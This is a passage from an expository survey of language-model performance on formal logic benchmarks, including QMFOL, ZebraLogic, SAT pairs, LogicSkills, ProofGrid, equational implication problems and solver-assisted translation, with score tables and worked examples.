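| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Sept. 2024) | 100.0 | 97.6 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 78.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | 100.0 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | 99.5 | 91.5 | 80.6 | 73.7 | 70.8 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
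| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 62.2 | 49.4 |

Claims with more ∈ relations also have slightly more variables on average, because the number of variables limits how many different relations a true claim can have. A true claim with three variables can have at most three, and one with ten relations needs at least five variables.

Adding a single negation lowered accuracy more than adding eight relations. One of the negated claims is ∃A¬∀B∀C(B ∉ A ∨ A ∉ C). "Not for all" means "for some, not", and denying an "or" means denying both parts, so the claim is equivalent to ∃A∃B∃C(B ∈ A ∧ A ∈ C), which is true. The models in the table were almost always right about claims with two relations and no negation, but none of the 26 scored above 62.5% on negated claims of any length. Several scored exactly 50.0% at nearly every length, which suggests that they always gave the same answer.

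Letting the models write out their reasoning solved much of this problem. On a mixed set of 756 claims, about 30% of which had one or two negations, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.3% when it could reason step by step, and GPT-4o's rose from 80.6% to 88.8%. But on 200 harder claims, DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.0% and GPT-4o 53.5%, even with written steps. These claims had 6 to 12 variables, 6 to 14 relations and up to four negations, and refuting a false claim required at least three relations. GPT-4o gave no clear answer on 9.5% of the harder claims, and these were counted as wrong.

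Reasoning models did far better on the hard set. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 scored 98.5% and o3-mini scored 96.5%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 95.5%. At low effort, o3-mini's score fell to 56.5%. The best models of February 2025 had nearly solved this test, but even its largest claims are small enough for a person to check on paper in a few minutes.

### Building a question in QMFOL

*QMFOL* lets researchers separately set the depth of a proof, the complexity of its rules and the number of irrelevant premises. It uses properties but no relations, so it tests the smallest fragment of first-order logic described earlier.

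The program first chains as many rules as the chosen depth. For a depth of 2, the rules might be "everyone careful is patient" and "everyone patient is kind". It then widens them by repeatedly picking a rule at random and adding a new property, either with "and" in the condition or with "or" in the conclusion. After two such additions, the rules might be:

1. Everyone who is careful and rested is patient.
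2. Everyone who is patient is kind or shy.

Together they imply that everyone who is careful and rested is kind or shy. The program derives questions with three possible answers from this combined rule:

- **True.** If everyone is rested and nobody is shy, then everyone who is careful is kind.
- **False.** On the same facts, the premises contradict the conclusion that someone is careful but not kind.
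- **Unknown.** If everyone is careful and rested, it remains open whether everyone is kind, because some people might be shy instead. Likewise, if everyone is kind, it remains open whether everyone is careful.

Distractors are extra rules that share properties with the real rules but do not affect the answer. The program either copies a rule and replaces one of its properties with a new one ("everyone who is careful and tall is patient"), or writes a new rule that links an existing property to one to four new properties. It then shuffles all the premises.

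DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model used in its reasoning mode, turns the formulas into English about food, animals, a university or mathematics. It then translates the English back into logic, and the theorem prover Vampire works out the answer. If this differs from the intended answer, the model writes the English again. Two translation errors could cancel out, so the researchers checked 50 questions by hand. They found no inconsistencies, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The strongest model tested, from a different developer, agreed with 99% of the labels, which is better evidence that they are reliable.

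The finished test has 2,880 questions, three for each combination of four depths and four widths (5, 10, 15 or 20), three possible answers, five distractor counts and four topics. Guessing would score 33%.

### Scores by answer, distractors and topic

The table gives percentage accuracy on *QMFOL* overall, by correct answer, and with no distractors or 20.

| Model | Overall | True | False | Unknown | No distractors | 20 distractors |
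|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.03 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.40 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.19 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 90.87 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.03 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 76.22 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 87.7 | 66.2 |
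| Qwen3-32B | 63.47 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.31 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort remained accurate even when depth and width were both 20. Accuracy fell by 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width. More accurate models did not always generate more text. GPT-5.4 at high effort used about 2,700 tokens per question, compared with about 12,500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15,000 for Qwen3.5-27B.

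DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had an advantage, because the test includes only questions that it had translated back correctly enough to recover the answer. Any advantage was too small to put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

Most models were worst at recognising false conclusions. In one question, the premises imply that animals with webbed feet and no stripes cannot build nests, and the conclusion is that such a nest-building animal exists. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote that the premises do not establish that there is one, missed that they rule it out, and answered "unknown". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" for 87.7% of the false conclusions, so its 92.0% accuracy on questions where "unknown" was correct is weak evidence that it can apply logic. Even at high effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "unknown" for 30% of the false conclusions.

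Distractors lowered every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points with 20 distractors, which added about 600 tokens on average. When the researchers instead added 600 tokens of filler labelled as unimportant, it lost only one point. The extra length therefore does little harm by itself, although labelled filler is much easier to ignore than an irrelevant rule, such as one about patience. Some answers changed from wrong to right after distractors were added, and the researchers suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. Chance is a simpler explanation, because they collected only one answer per question and a model's answers vary between attempts.

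Topic made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at high effort, but DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on questions about a university and 77.9% on questions about mathematics with the same logical structures. In one of the mathematics questions, a premise states that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The test's answer is "unknown", but DeepSeek-V3.2 used outside knowledge that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1, and are therefore odd, to conclude that there could be none.

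The researchers count this as a failure to rely on the premises alone, as in the experiments on belief bias, but the question is partly at fault. The translation instructions required the properties to be independent, and "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" are not. Anyone who gives "Mersenne number" its ordinary meaning and accepts the premise should reach the model's answer. The label is correct only if the words are treated as arbitrary names. Translating the English back into logic cannot reveal this problem, because the formulas do not contain the meanings of the words.

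Because the rules concern one individual at a time, a solver can usually pick an arbitrary person or animal and treat its properties as true-or-false statements. High scores on *QMFOL* show that the best models can combine "and", "or", "not" and "if" over twenty rules with many irrelevant premises, but they don't show whether a model can track who teaches whom or distinguish "everyone admires someone" from "someone is admired by everyone".

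### Puzzles with more possible solutions

Some problems have no obvious chain of steps to follow and require the solver to search for an arrangement that satisfies many conditions at once. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested models on logic-grid puzzles of this kind. One has three houses in a row, whose occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

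- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and is not in the second house, so Eric is in the third and the cook is in the second. Eric must then be the photographer. Arnold is in the second house, which leaves Peter in the first with tea and gardening.

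Each kind of attribute can be distributed among *N* houses in *N*! ways, so a puzzle with *M* kinds of attribute has (*N*!)ᴹ possible arrangements before the clues are applied. This example has 6³ = 216, and a puzzle with six houses and six kinds of attribute has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The clues can be written with quantifiers, but "for every house" covers only a few houses, so each clue reduces to a list of propositional statements.

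Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole grid was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, by number of possible arrangements.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
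| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The comparison slightly favours o1 because its score is the best of three runs, but both reasoning models solved many puzzles that were much too hard for the ordinary models.

The number of arrangements is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a good clue can eliminate billions at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often the Z3 solver reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no such conflicts, like the one about Eric, Peter and Arnold, can usually be solved by direct inference. Most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than 20 conflicts. Up to that point, o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer, although the puzzles were getting harder.

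Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o only if someone else could recognise the right answer. When it tried each puzzle with between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ possible arrangements 128 times, at least one attempt was correct for 49% of the puzzles, but a majority vote among the attempts solved only 7.5%. For puzzles with 10¹⁰ arrangements or more, at least one of the 128 attempts was correct only 7% of the time.

These scores date from early 2025. Newer scores on the same puzzles would be hard to interpret because many of the puzzles have since appeared in training data, including Olmo 3's. *ZebraExtreme*, the larger set in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), uses puzzles with even more possible arrangements.

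### Pairs of formulas that differ by one change

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, removed the story altogether and gave models propositional formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some combination of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. For example, no combination satisfies

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B)

because each bracket rules out one of the four combinations. If the last bracket becomes (A ∨ ¬B), the formula is satisfiable, with A and B both true.

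Ordinary accuracy can be misleading on this task. Random formulas with few brackets per variable are nearly always satisfiable, and those with many are nearly always unsatisfiable. With 75 variables and three items in each bracket, most models had high accuracy at 3.5 brackets per variable. At 5 or more, accuracy dropped towards zero for most models because they kept answering "satisfiable".

Zhang, Chen and Chen paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version made by a single edit, such as adding or removing one "not". A model got credit only if it judged both formulas in a pair correctly, so always giving the same answer scores zero and guessing at random scores 25% on average. They used 70 pairs for each number of variables.

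GPT-5 judged 79% of the pairs correctly at 25 variables. Models without reasoning typically scored below 20%, even though their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. At 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% score is therefore based on few pairs and may reflect the time limit as much as the model's reasoning.

GPT-5 remained highly consistent at 50 variables when each bracket had only two items, so more variables do not always make a formula this difficult. These formulas can be solved quickly because if A ∨ B holds and A is false, B must be true, and a solver can follow one implication after another. With three items, ruling out one still leaves a choice, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The formulas with two items per bracket probably also had fewer brackets, which would make them easier to read as well as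 to solve.

Rewriting a problem can also make it larger. Zhang, Chen and Chen converted the formulas with three items per bracket into equivalent graph problems, in which the model had to decide whether a limited number of points could touch every line. At 25 variables, GPT-5's score on the pairs fell from 79% with formulas to about 27% with graphs. The textbook conversion turns 25 variables and 90 brackets into a graph of 320 points, so the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 reasons worse about graphs than about formulas.

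The models' preference for "satisfiable" resembles their errors on the other tests. Z3 also checks entailment by testing satisfiability, so wrongly answering "satisfiable" is the same logical mistake as wrongly answering "does not follow", the common error on PROLONG. Calling a false conclusion "unknown" in *QMFOL* is similar, since the model has missed a contradiction. Models plausibly make all three errors because they fail to find a proof or contradiction and treat that failure as evidence that none exists. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

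### Why depth 20 can be easy or hard

GPT-5.4 at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy on *QMFOL* questions of depth 20. At the same nominal depth in PROLONG, whose problems differ in several ways, every model's accuracy had fallen, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 67%.

| | *QMFOL*, depth 20 | PROLONG, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 20, plus up to 20 distractors | 1,820 |
| Separate facts | One or two statements | 4,855 |
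| Length of text | About 1,380 tokens at width 20 | 45,870 tokens |
| Relations | None | Yes, with the order of names sometimes reversed |
| "Or" and "not" | Yes | No |
| Possible answers | Three | Two |

Neither study separates the effects of these differences, so any explanation is an inference. The most important difference is probably the number of rules. A proof of depth 20 uses a single chain of 20 rules in *QMFOL* but has more than 4,000 goals in PROLONG. If its errors were independent, a model that completes 99.9% of steps correctly would finish about 98% of proofs with 20 steps but only about 1% of those with 4,255.

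PROLONG's programs of depth 8 have a median of 1,329 tokens, about as many as the largest *QMFOL* questions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still highly accurate at that length. Qwen3.5-27B, the only model in both studies, scored 92% on *QMFOL* but sometimes ran out of output tokens in the tests by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, even at depth 10. Reading more text and writing more reasoning may each have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

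Models can also make errors with relations. Some PROLONG rules reverse the order of the names in a relation, and a model that fails to swap them will search for the wrong fact and may conclude that the goal is unprovable. This error cannot occur in *QMFOL*, where each property applies to one individual. A version of PROLONG with the same number of rules but no relations would show how much the swaps affect accuracy.

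Problem size cannot explain every failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 86% on *QMFOL* questions with no distractors, although these are short. Its errors were mainly in distinguishing "false" from "unknown", which PROLONG does not test because it allows only two answers.

Older models probably do not explain the lower scores on PROLONG either. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after GPT-5.4, and both studies used high reasoning effort where it was available. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and the full GPT-5.4 were not tested on PROLONG, and GPT-5.5 was not tested on *QMFOL*, so the two best results come from different models.

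## Writing formulas, countermodels and proofs

A model can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, by using a shortcut or by making two mistakes that cancel out. On PROLONG, for example, GPT-5.5 was sometimes right that a conclusion was unprovable but wrong about the reason. Luck helps much less when the model has to write a formula, a countermodel or a proof, and a program can check all three.

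Countermodels are the easiest to check. When the domain has only two or three objects, a program can work out directly whether the premises are true and the conclusion false. A program can check a proof by comparing each line with the rules of the system. A prover such as Z3 checks a formula by searching for a situation in which the language model's formula and a reference formula differ in truth value. If there is none, the two are equivalent. These checks test only the answer, so they cannot rule out that the language model recalled it from memory unless the problem is also new.

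### Three exercises from a logic course

Rabern and colleagues built LogicSkills around three exercises that logic students practise. All the sentences belong to the two-variable fragment, without the identity sign "=". "A human chased a donkey that chased it", for example, becomes ∃x∃y((Nx ∧ My) ∧ (Rxy ∧ Ryx)), where N means "is human", M means "is a donkey" and R means "chased". These are simple examples of the three tasks:

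- Translation: the model receives "All raths are uffish" and a key, with F for "is a rath" and G for "is uffish". It has to write ∀x(Fx → Gx) or an equivalent formula.
- Countermodel: the model receives an invalid argument in symbols, from ∀x(Fx → Gx) and Ga to Fa, and the domain {0, 1}. One correct answer is F = {0}, G = {0, 1} and a = 1.
- Validity: the model receives the premises "All raths are uffish" and "Zindle is a rath" with six possible conclusions. It has to select "Zindle is uffish" and reject the others, such as "Only raths are uffish".

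In the countermodel, 0 is the only F and is also a G, so the first premise is true. The name *a* refers to 1, which is a G but not an F, so the second premise is true and the conclusion is false. Of the 32 ways to choose F, G and *a* on this domain, 6 are countermodels, so a random choice would succeed about one time in five in this simple case. Z3 confirmed that every argument in the countermodel task has a countermodel on the given domain.

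The main test has 600 translation questions, 600 validity questions and 300 countermodel questions. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity but only 10.0% on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. The reasoning model o3 scored 98.8% on validity, 98.7% on countermodels and 95.3% on translation.

GPT-4o could usually find the conclusion that follows but could rarely construct a countermodel to an invalid argument. Formatting explains only a small part of this gap. Across all models, 73% of the 2,020 wrong countermodels were complete and well formed but did not refute the argument, typically because they made a premise false. The validity questions are also in words and offer options, while the countermodel questions are in symbols and offer none, which might make them harder for a student too. But the prompts for both tasks allowed any amount of reasoning, and o3 did equally well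 on both.

Nonsense words made as little difference to translation as to judging validity. The models averaged 70.7% on English sentences and 69.2% on nonsense ones, so they did not need familiar vocabulary to find the logical form.

One way to judge an argument is to translate it into first-order logic and look for a countermodel, so practice in translating and finding countermodels might be expected to help with judging arguments. Rabern and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100,000 translations, 100,000 countermodels or both. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent on new English or symbolic questions.

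| Extra training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Translations | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

Each kind of practice improved only the task it covered. After training on both tasks, the model's accuracy on validity dropped to 21.3%, mostly because it often wrote long derivations that never reached an answer. It chose one of the six options only 61% of the time, compared with 97% before. When it did choose, it was right 35.0% of the time, almost the same as the original 37.7%, so the drop does not mean that it became worse at logic. A model with 3 billion parameters and no validity exercises in its extra training is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that a model can learn to write correct formulas without learning to use them.

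### Proofs that a program can check line by line

Arkoudas and Batzoglou go further with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most of the tasks use a proof language called NDL, which is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Suppose that the premise named "both" is A & B and the premise named "rule" is A ==> C, which is how NDL writes A → C. A proof of C takes two lines:

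```
first := left-and on both;
C BY mp on rule, first;
```

The first line takes the left half of A & B, which is A, and names it "first". The second applies modus ponens (mp) to A ==> C and A. Writing "C BY" makes the checker report an error if the step yields anything other than C.

A strict checker can reject a proof over a trivial slip. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy for proving a long formula: assume the "if" part, split it into four statements and derive the two halves of the conclusion separately, using a proof by contradiction for one piece. But its formal proof failed within a few lines. NDL parses p & q & r as p & (q & r), so taking the left half gives p. Gemini had written p & q, as if the formula were (p & q) & r.

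Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that repairs minor slips and stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that does not follow. It adds missing brackets, accepts B & A in place of A & B, and treats "not not A" as A. On 400 proofs in the basic proof-writing task, it made 1,012 repairs for o4-mini, 79 for GPT-5.2 and 41 for Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models needed fewer repairs but generally gained more from them, because weaker models' proofs often had serious errors as well. The lenient score better measures whether a model can find a proof. Someone who wants to run the proof in other software needs the strict score, which also reflects whether the model followed the prompt's explanation of how NDL groups its symbols.

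The test covered 24 models released from late 2024 onward. On the basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. With the lenient checker, the best models scored close to 100%. Three-quarters of the problems have three letters or fewer, so they have at most eight combinations of true and false, even though they look complicated.

A harder division uses families of problems known to be computationally difficult. o3 wrote correct proofs for 22% of these problems and o4-mini for 6%. Some of ProofGrid's challenge tasks were not solved by any model, especially those that require tracking many constraints at once. The problems and their expected proofs are only a few pages long, so context window size does not explain these failures.

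Arkoudas and Batzoglou also built an index that compares the steps in a model's proofs with its separate judgments of the same inferences. Even the strongest models often rejected steps that they had written themselves, so a failed proof does not always mean that a model lacks the relevant logical knowledge.

ProofGrid provides only partial evidence about first-order logic, because most of its tasks are propositional and the rest use equations. Proofs with quantifiers must meet extra conditions that are easy to get wrong. For example, given "someone is a musician", a proof may name that person, but the name must be new. Reusing the name "ana" would let the proof conclude that Ana is a musician, which does not follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say the difficulty of programming such rules correctly is one reason many tests that are nominally about first-order logic use very little of it.

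### Implications between equations

Equations are closer to first-order logic, because a law such as x * y = y * x has an unwritten "for all x and y" in front of it. The Equational Theories Project compared 4,694 such laws about a single operation, written * here, which need not resemble multiplication. Any set with such an operation is a possible situation, called a magma. The question is whether every magma that satisfies one law also satisfies another.

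Garrett Birkhoff proved that when one equational law implies another, there is always a proof that uses only substitution and replacement of equals, as *Rózsa* (2026) explains. For example, the law a * b = a implies ((x * y) * z) * w = x. Applying the law three times removes w, then z, then y.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who launched the Equational Theories Project, gives a typical problem in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), on the blog What's new: does x * (y * z) = (z * w) * w imply x * (y * x) = (x * y) * z? A single countermodel is enough to prove that the answer to such a problem is no. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes how one finite magma can refute many implications at once.

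The first law does not imply the second. One countermodel uses the numbers 0 to 4, with 1 * 2 = 3, 3 * 1 = 4 and every other product equal to 0. The first law holds because both sides are always 0. On the left side, y * z is always 0, 3 or 4, and any product with one of these as its second factor is 0. On the right side, z * w is non-zero only for 1 * 2 = 3 and 3 * 1 = 4, and multiplying by the same w again gives 3 * 2 = 0 and 4 * 1 = 0. But the second law fails for x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1, because 1 * (2 * 1) = 0 while (1 * 2) * 1 = 4. No magma with fewer than five elements refutes the implication, so a language model that tries only magmas with two or three elements could wrongly conclude that it holds.

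Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis used these problems for a contest. In its first stage, models only had to answer true or false, using a "cheat sheet" of up to 10 kilobytes that the contestants wrote. According to What's new, small, cheap models were right about 50% of the time without help and 55–60% with a good cheat sheet, while frontier systems could settle many of the problems.

In *Less Is More*, one contestant, Cázares (2026), tested more than 40 cheat sheets. Without a cheat sheet, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 92% on ordinary problems but only 59.75% on 400 hard ones, where it recognised 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. This bias is the opposite of the one on PROLONG, where models tended to call provable conclusions unprovable, so models do not always default to "does not follow" when a problem is hard.

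The contest also shows that a correct answer may be weak evidence of deduction. With one contestant's cheat sheet, gpt-oss-120b scored 99.0% on one set of hard problems and 56.3% on another. A different entry contained no mathematics. Its instructions were to measure five surface features of the first equation, such as its number of variables, and follow a fixed set of rules. This entry scored 80.0% on the first set and 59.0% on the second. Cázares concludes that the models classify patterns instead of proving anything. That conclusion fits the results from these cheat sheets well, but it is less certain for stronger models working without them.

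The second stage of the SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* removed this problem by requiring a certificate with every answer. The certificate is a countermodel if the implication is false, and a proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, if it is true. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) reports that the same automatic judge checks both kinds. But a certificate need not come from a language model's reasoning. The paper's solver uses conventional search, first for direct implications and simple countermodels, then for proofs and more elaborate countermodels for the remaining problems.

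### When every countermodel is infinite

A finite search cannot settle some equational problems. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) generated new laws that a theorem prover had shown to fail in every finite magma with two or more elements. Each law therefore either forces all elements to be equal or holds in some infinite magma. The task is to decide which and prove it.

The first test gave three OpenAI models 63 laws that force all elements to be equal. Most of the proofs need only about three applications of the law, and a simple search program finds all 63 in under five seconds. The models had three attempts at each law, with feedback, and a program converted their chains of equations into Lean. The reasoning model o3 proved 6, or 9 when the prompt included intermediate results. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini proved none. Most failures came from steps that misapplied the law. In a second run, o3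 proved only one of the nine laws again, so the difference between 6 and 9 may be due to chance.

The models also tried 25 laws that eight configurations of leading theorem provers had failed to settle. To describe an infinite magma, a model could submit a short list of simpler equations, which had to imply the law without forcing all elements to be equal. In one case, o4-mini submitted y * (x * y) = x and x * (z * y) = x * y. These imply the law, but the second equation turns y * (x * y) into y * y, so the first becomes x = y * y. Every x therefore equals the same element, so the magma has only one element. Of o3's 25 final submissions, 23 failed in this way and the other two did not imply the law.

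The easy laws are the more informative part of the test, because conventional programs also failed on the hard ones. On the easy laws, o3 could rarely write even a three-step proof in this unfamiliar notation, despite its near-perfect scores on LogicSkills. Substituting long expressions into a law with several variables is error-prone, and LogicSkills requires much less of it. But these scores don't establish the limits of current models, because o3 and o4-mini date from early 2025 and Xie, Ye and Zhang tested no 2026 frontier model.

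### Leaving the deduction to a theorem prover

A model can avoid mistakes in deduction by translating the problem into formulas and leaving the deduction to a theorem prover. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, made this approach well known. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the model so that the model could correct its formulas. LINC had the model produce several translations and took a majority vote on the resulting answers.

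The gains were large at first. With GPT-4, Logic-LM reported scores about 12 percentage points higher than chain of thought on both ProofWriter and a set of ordering puzzles. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, allowing each only one attempt. The table shows percentage accuracy on ProofWriter problems of depth 5.

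| Model | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 | 98.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 | 98.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.87 | 98.61 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60 | 98.66 |

On PrOntoQA, all four models scored 100% with and without the solver, and on the ordering puzzles the solver slightly lowered their scores. Averaged over the three tests, the solver changed each model's score by less than one point. The tests had become too easy to show much difference, and their problems have been public for years.

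The solver still helped on newly generated problems. The two methods were about equally accurate up to 5 steps, but the solver was ahead by 14 points on problems with 14 to 17 steps. The quality checks may have made this advantage look smaller than it is, because Wang and colleagues discarded problems when a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's label. This could remove some of the problems on which chain of thought is least accurate.

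Accuracy with the solver also fell as proofs became longer, although the solver does not get worse at deduction. A longer proof needs more formulas, and one bad translation can block it. For example, models sometimes gave the same property two different names, so the solver could not connect a fact with the rule that used it.

Translating a problem into formulas is easier than deduction for some models but not all. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B nearly matched GPT-5 when both used a solver. The smallest DeepSeek R1 models failed almost completely because they worked on the problem in ordinary language instead of writing formulas.

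A solver is useful only if the model's translations are more reliable than its own deductions, so adding one could lower a strong reasoning model's accuracy. On LogicSkills, o3 translated 95.3% of sentences correctly. If its errors were independent, it would correctly translate a whole argument with five premises and one conclusion about 75% of the time (0.953⁶). Yet it answered 98.8% of the validity questions correctly without a solver. This comparison is rough, because some translation errors do not affect the answer and the sentences in the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

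### A mistranslation that reverses the answer

Suppose that only musicians are patient, and that Ben is a musician. Does it follow that Ben is patient? The first premise means that anyone who is patient is a musician:

∀x(Patient(x) → Musician(x))

It leaves open whether all musicians are patient. A situation in which Ben is the only person, and is a musician but not patient, is a countermodel, so the correct answer is no. But a model might read "only" as "all" and write:

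∀x(Musician(x) → Patient(x))

From this formula and Musician(ben), the prover correctly derives Patient(ben) and answers yes. Checking the proof again would not help, because the error is in the input formula.

Comparing the formula with a single reference translation would catch this error but could also reject good translations. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, possibly a different one, or that there is one book that every student read. The two meanings need different formulas, and either formula is an acceptable translation.

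*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without a reference formula. A conventional grammar program analyses the English sentence and lists its possible readings. Another program turns the readings into formulas, and Z3 checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. FOL-Proof certifies the translation if Z3 finds a match and rejects it if a complete search finds none. It gives no verdict if the sentence is too complicated or Z3 runs out of time.

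The table shows results for three small language models that translated problems from older tests, with a conventional program doing the deduction. The first method uses the first translation of each sentence that the program can run. The second answers a question only if FOL-Proof has certified the translation of every sentence. The third uses certified translations where they exist and unchecked ones elsewhere. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers among all questions, then among the questions answered.

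| Method | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 76.5 / 85.2 | 85.3 / 88.4 | 51.1 / 98.6 |
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100.0 | 70.2 / 100.0 | 56.7 / 100.0 |
| Certified where possible | 79.0 / 88.0 | 92.8 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100.0 |

With certified translations only, every answer given was correct, but about three-quarters of the ProofWriter questions got no answer, because a problem can be answered only if all its sentences are certified. That may be acceptable for some uses, such as verifying a safety rule, where someone might prefer no answer to a wrong one. The perfect accuracy may be hard to reproduce on ordinary prose, because these tests use simple, repetitive English and Clark and Katz adjusted the program to each test's conventions.

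A certificate also guarantees only that the grammar allows a reading. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" for a sentence of the form "Some A is not P". The grammar program permits that reading, but speakers rarely intend it. An inference from "some students are not patient" could then be wrong even though every formula had a certificate.

Language models are much less reliable as judges of translations. On a set of 2,000 longer sentences, half paired with a correct formula and half with a formula containing one deliberate error, the best model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. That model had 7 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably do better. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 formulas correctly.

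The models corrected more rejected translations when the feedback revealed more. They had up to three further attempts at each of 500 translations. They corrected 4.8% when told only to try again, 22.8% when FOL-Proof described the error, and 62.6% when the feedback included acceptable formulas, which they could simply copy.

Frontier models can write far more complex formal statements than these tests require. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine 2026 models on 341 tasks that involve formalising advanced mathematics in Lean, whose language is more expressive than first-order logic. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and all nine failed another 59. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of the 16 tasks in algebraic topology, twice as many as any other model. The tasks also require mathematical knowledge and familiarity with Lean, so a model may understand the logic of a sentence and still fail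 the task.

### Whether the model is applying logic

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a model that uses a prover is applying first-order logic. One view is that it is not, because the prover does the deduction. With a solver, Qwen3-32B scored nearly the same as GPT-5 on older tests despite being much smaller, and both scores depend heavily on the solver, which is a separate program. ProofGrid excludes problems that models could easily hand off to a solver, because Arkoudas and Batzoglou wanted to measure the models' own reasoning.

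The other view is that translation is part of applying logic. Rabern and colleagues count it among the three basic skills, and logic courses teach it. To translate "only musicians are patient", a model has to get the direction of the conditional right, and to translate "everyone admires someone", it has to put the quantifiers in the right order, neither of which a prover can do. Likewise, people who use software for long calculations are still responsible for setting them up correctly.

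The second view is right about translation, but the prover's deductions are not evidence about the model. If GPT-5 writes six correct formulas and Z3 finds a forty-step proof, this shows that GPT-5 can express the problem in first-order logic, not that it can find such a proof. The distinction matters less to someone who only needs a correct answer, since the model and prover together can find one that neither would have found alone. It matters more when the model has no prover, or when the problem is too hard for the prover and someone has to find the key idea.

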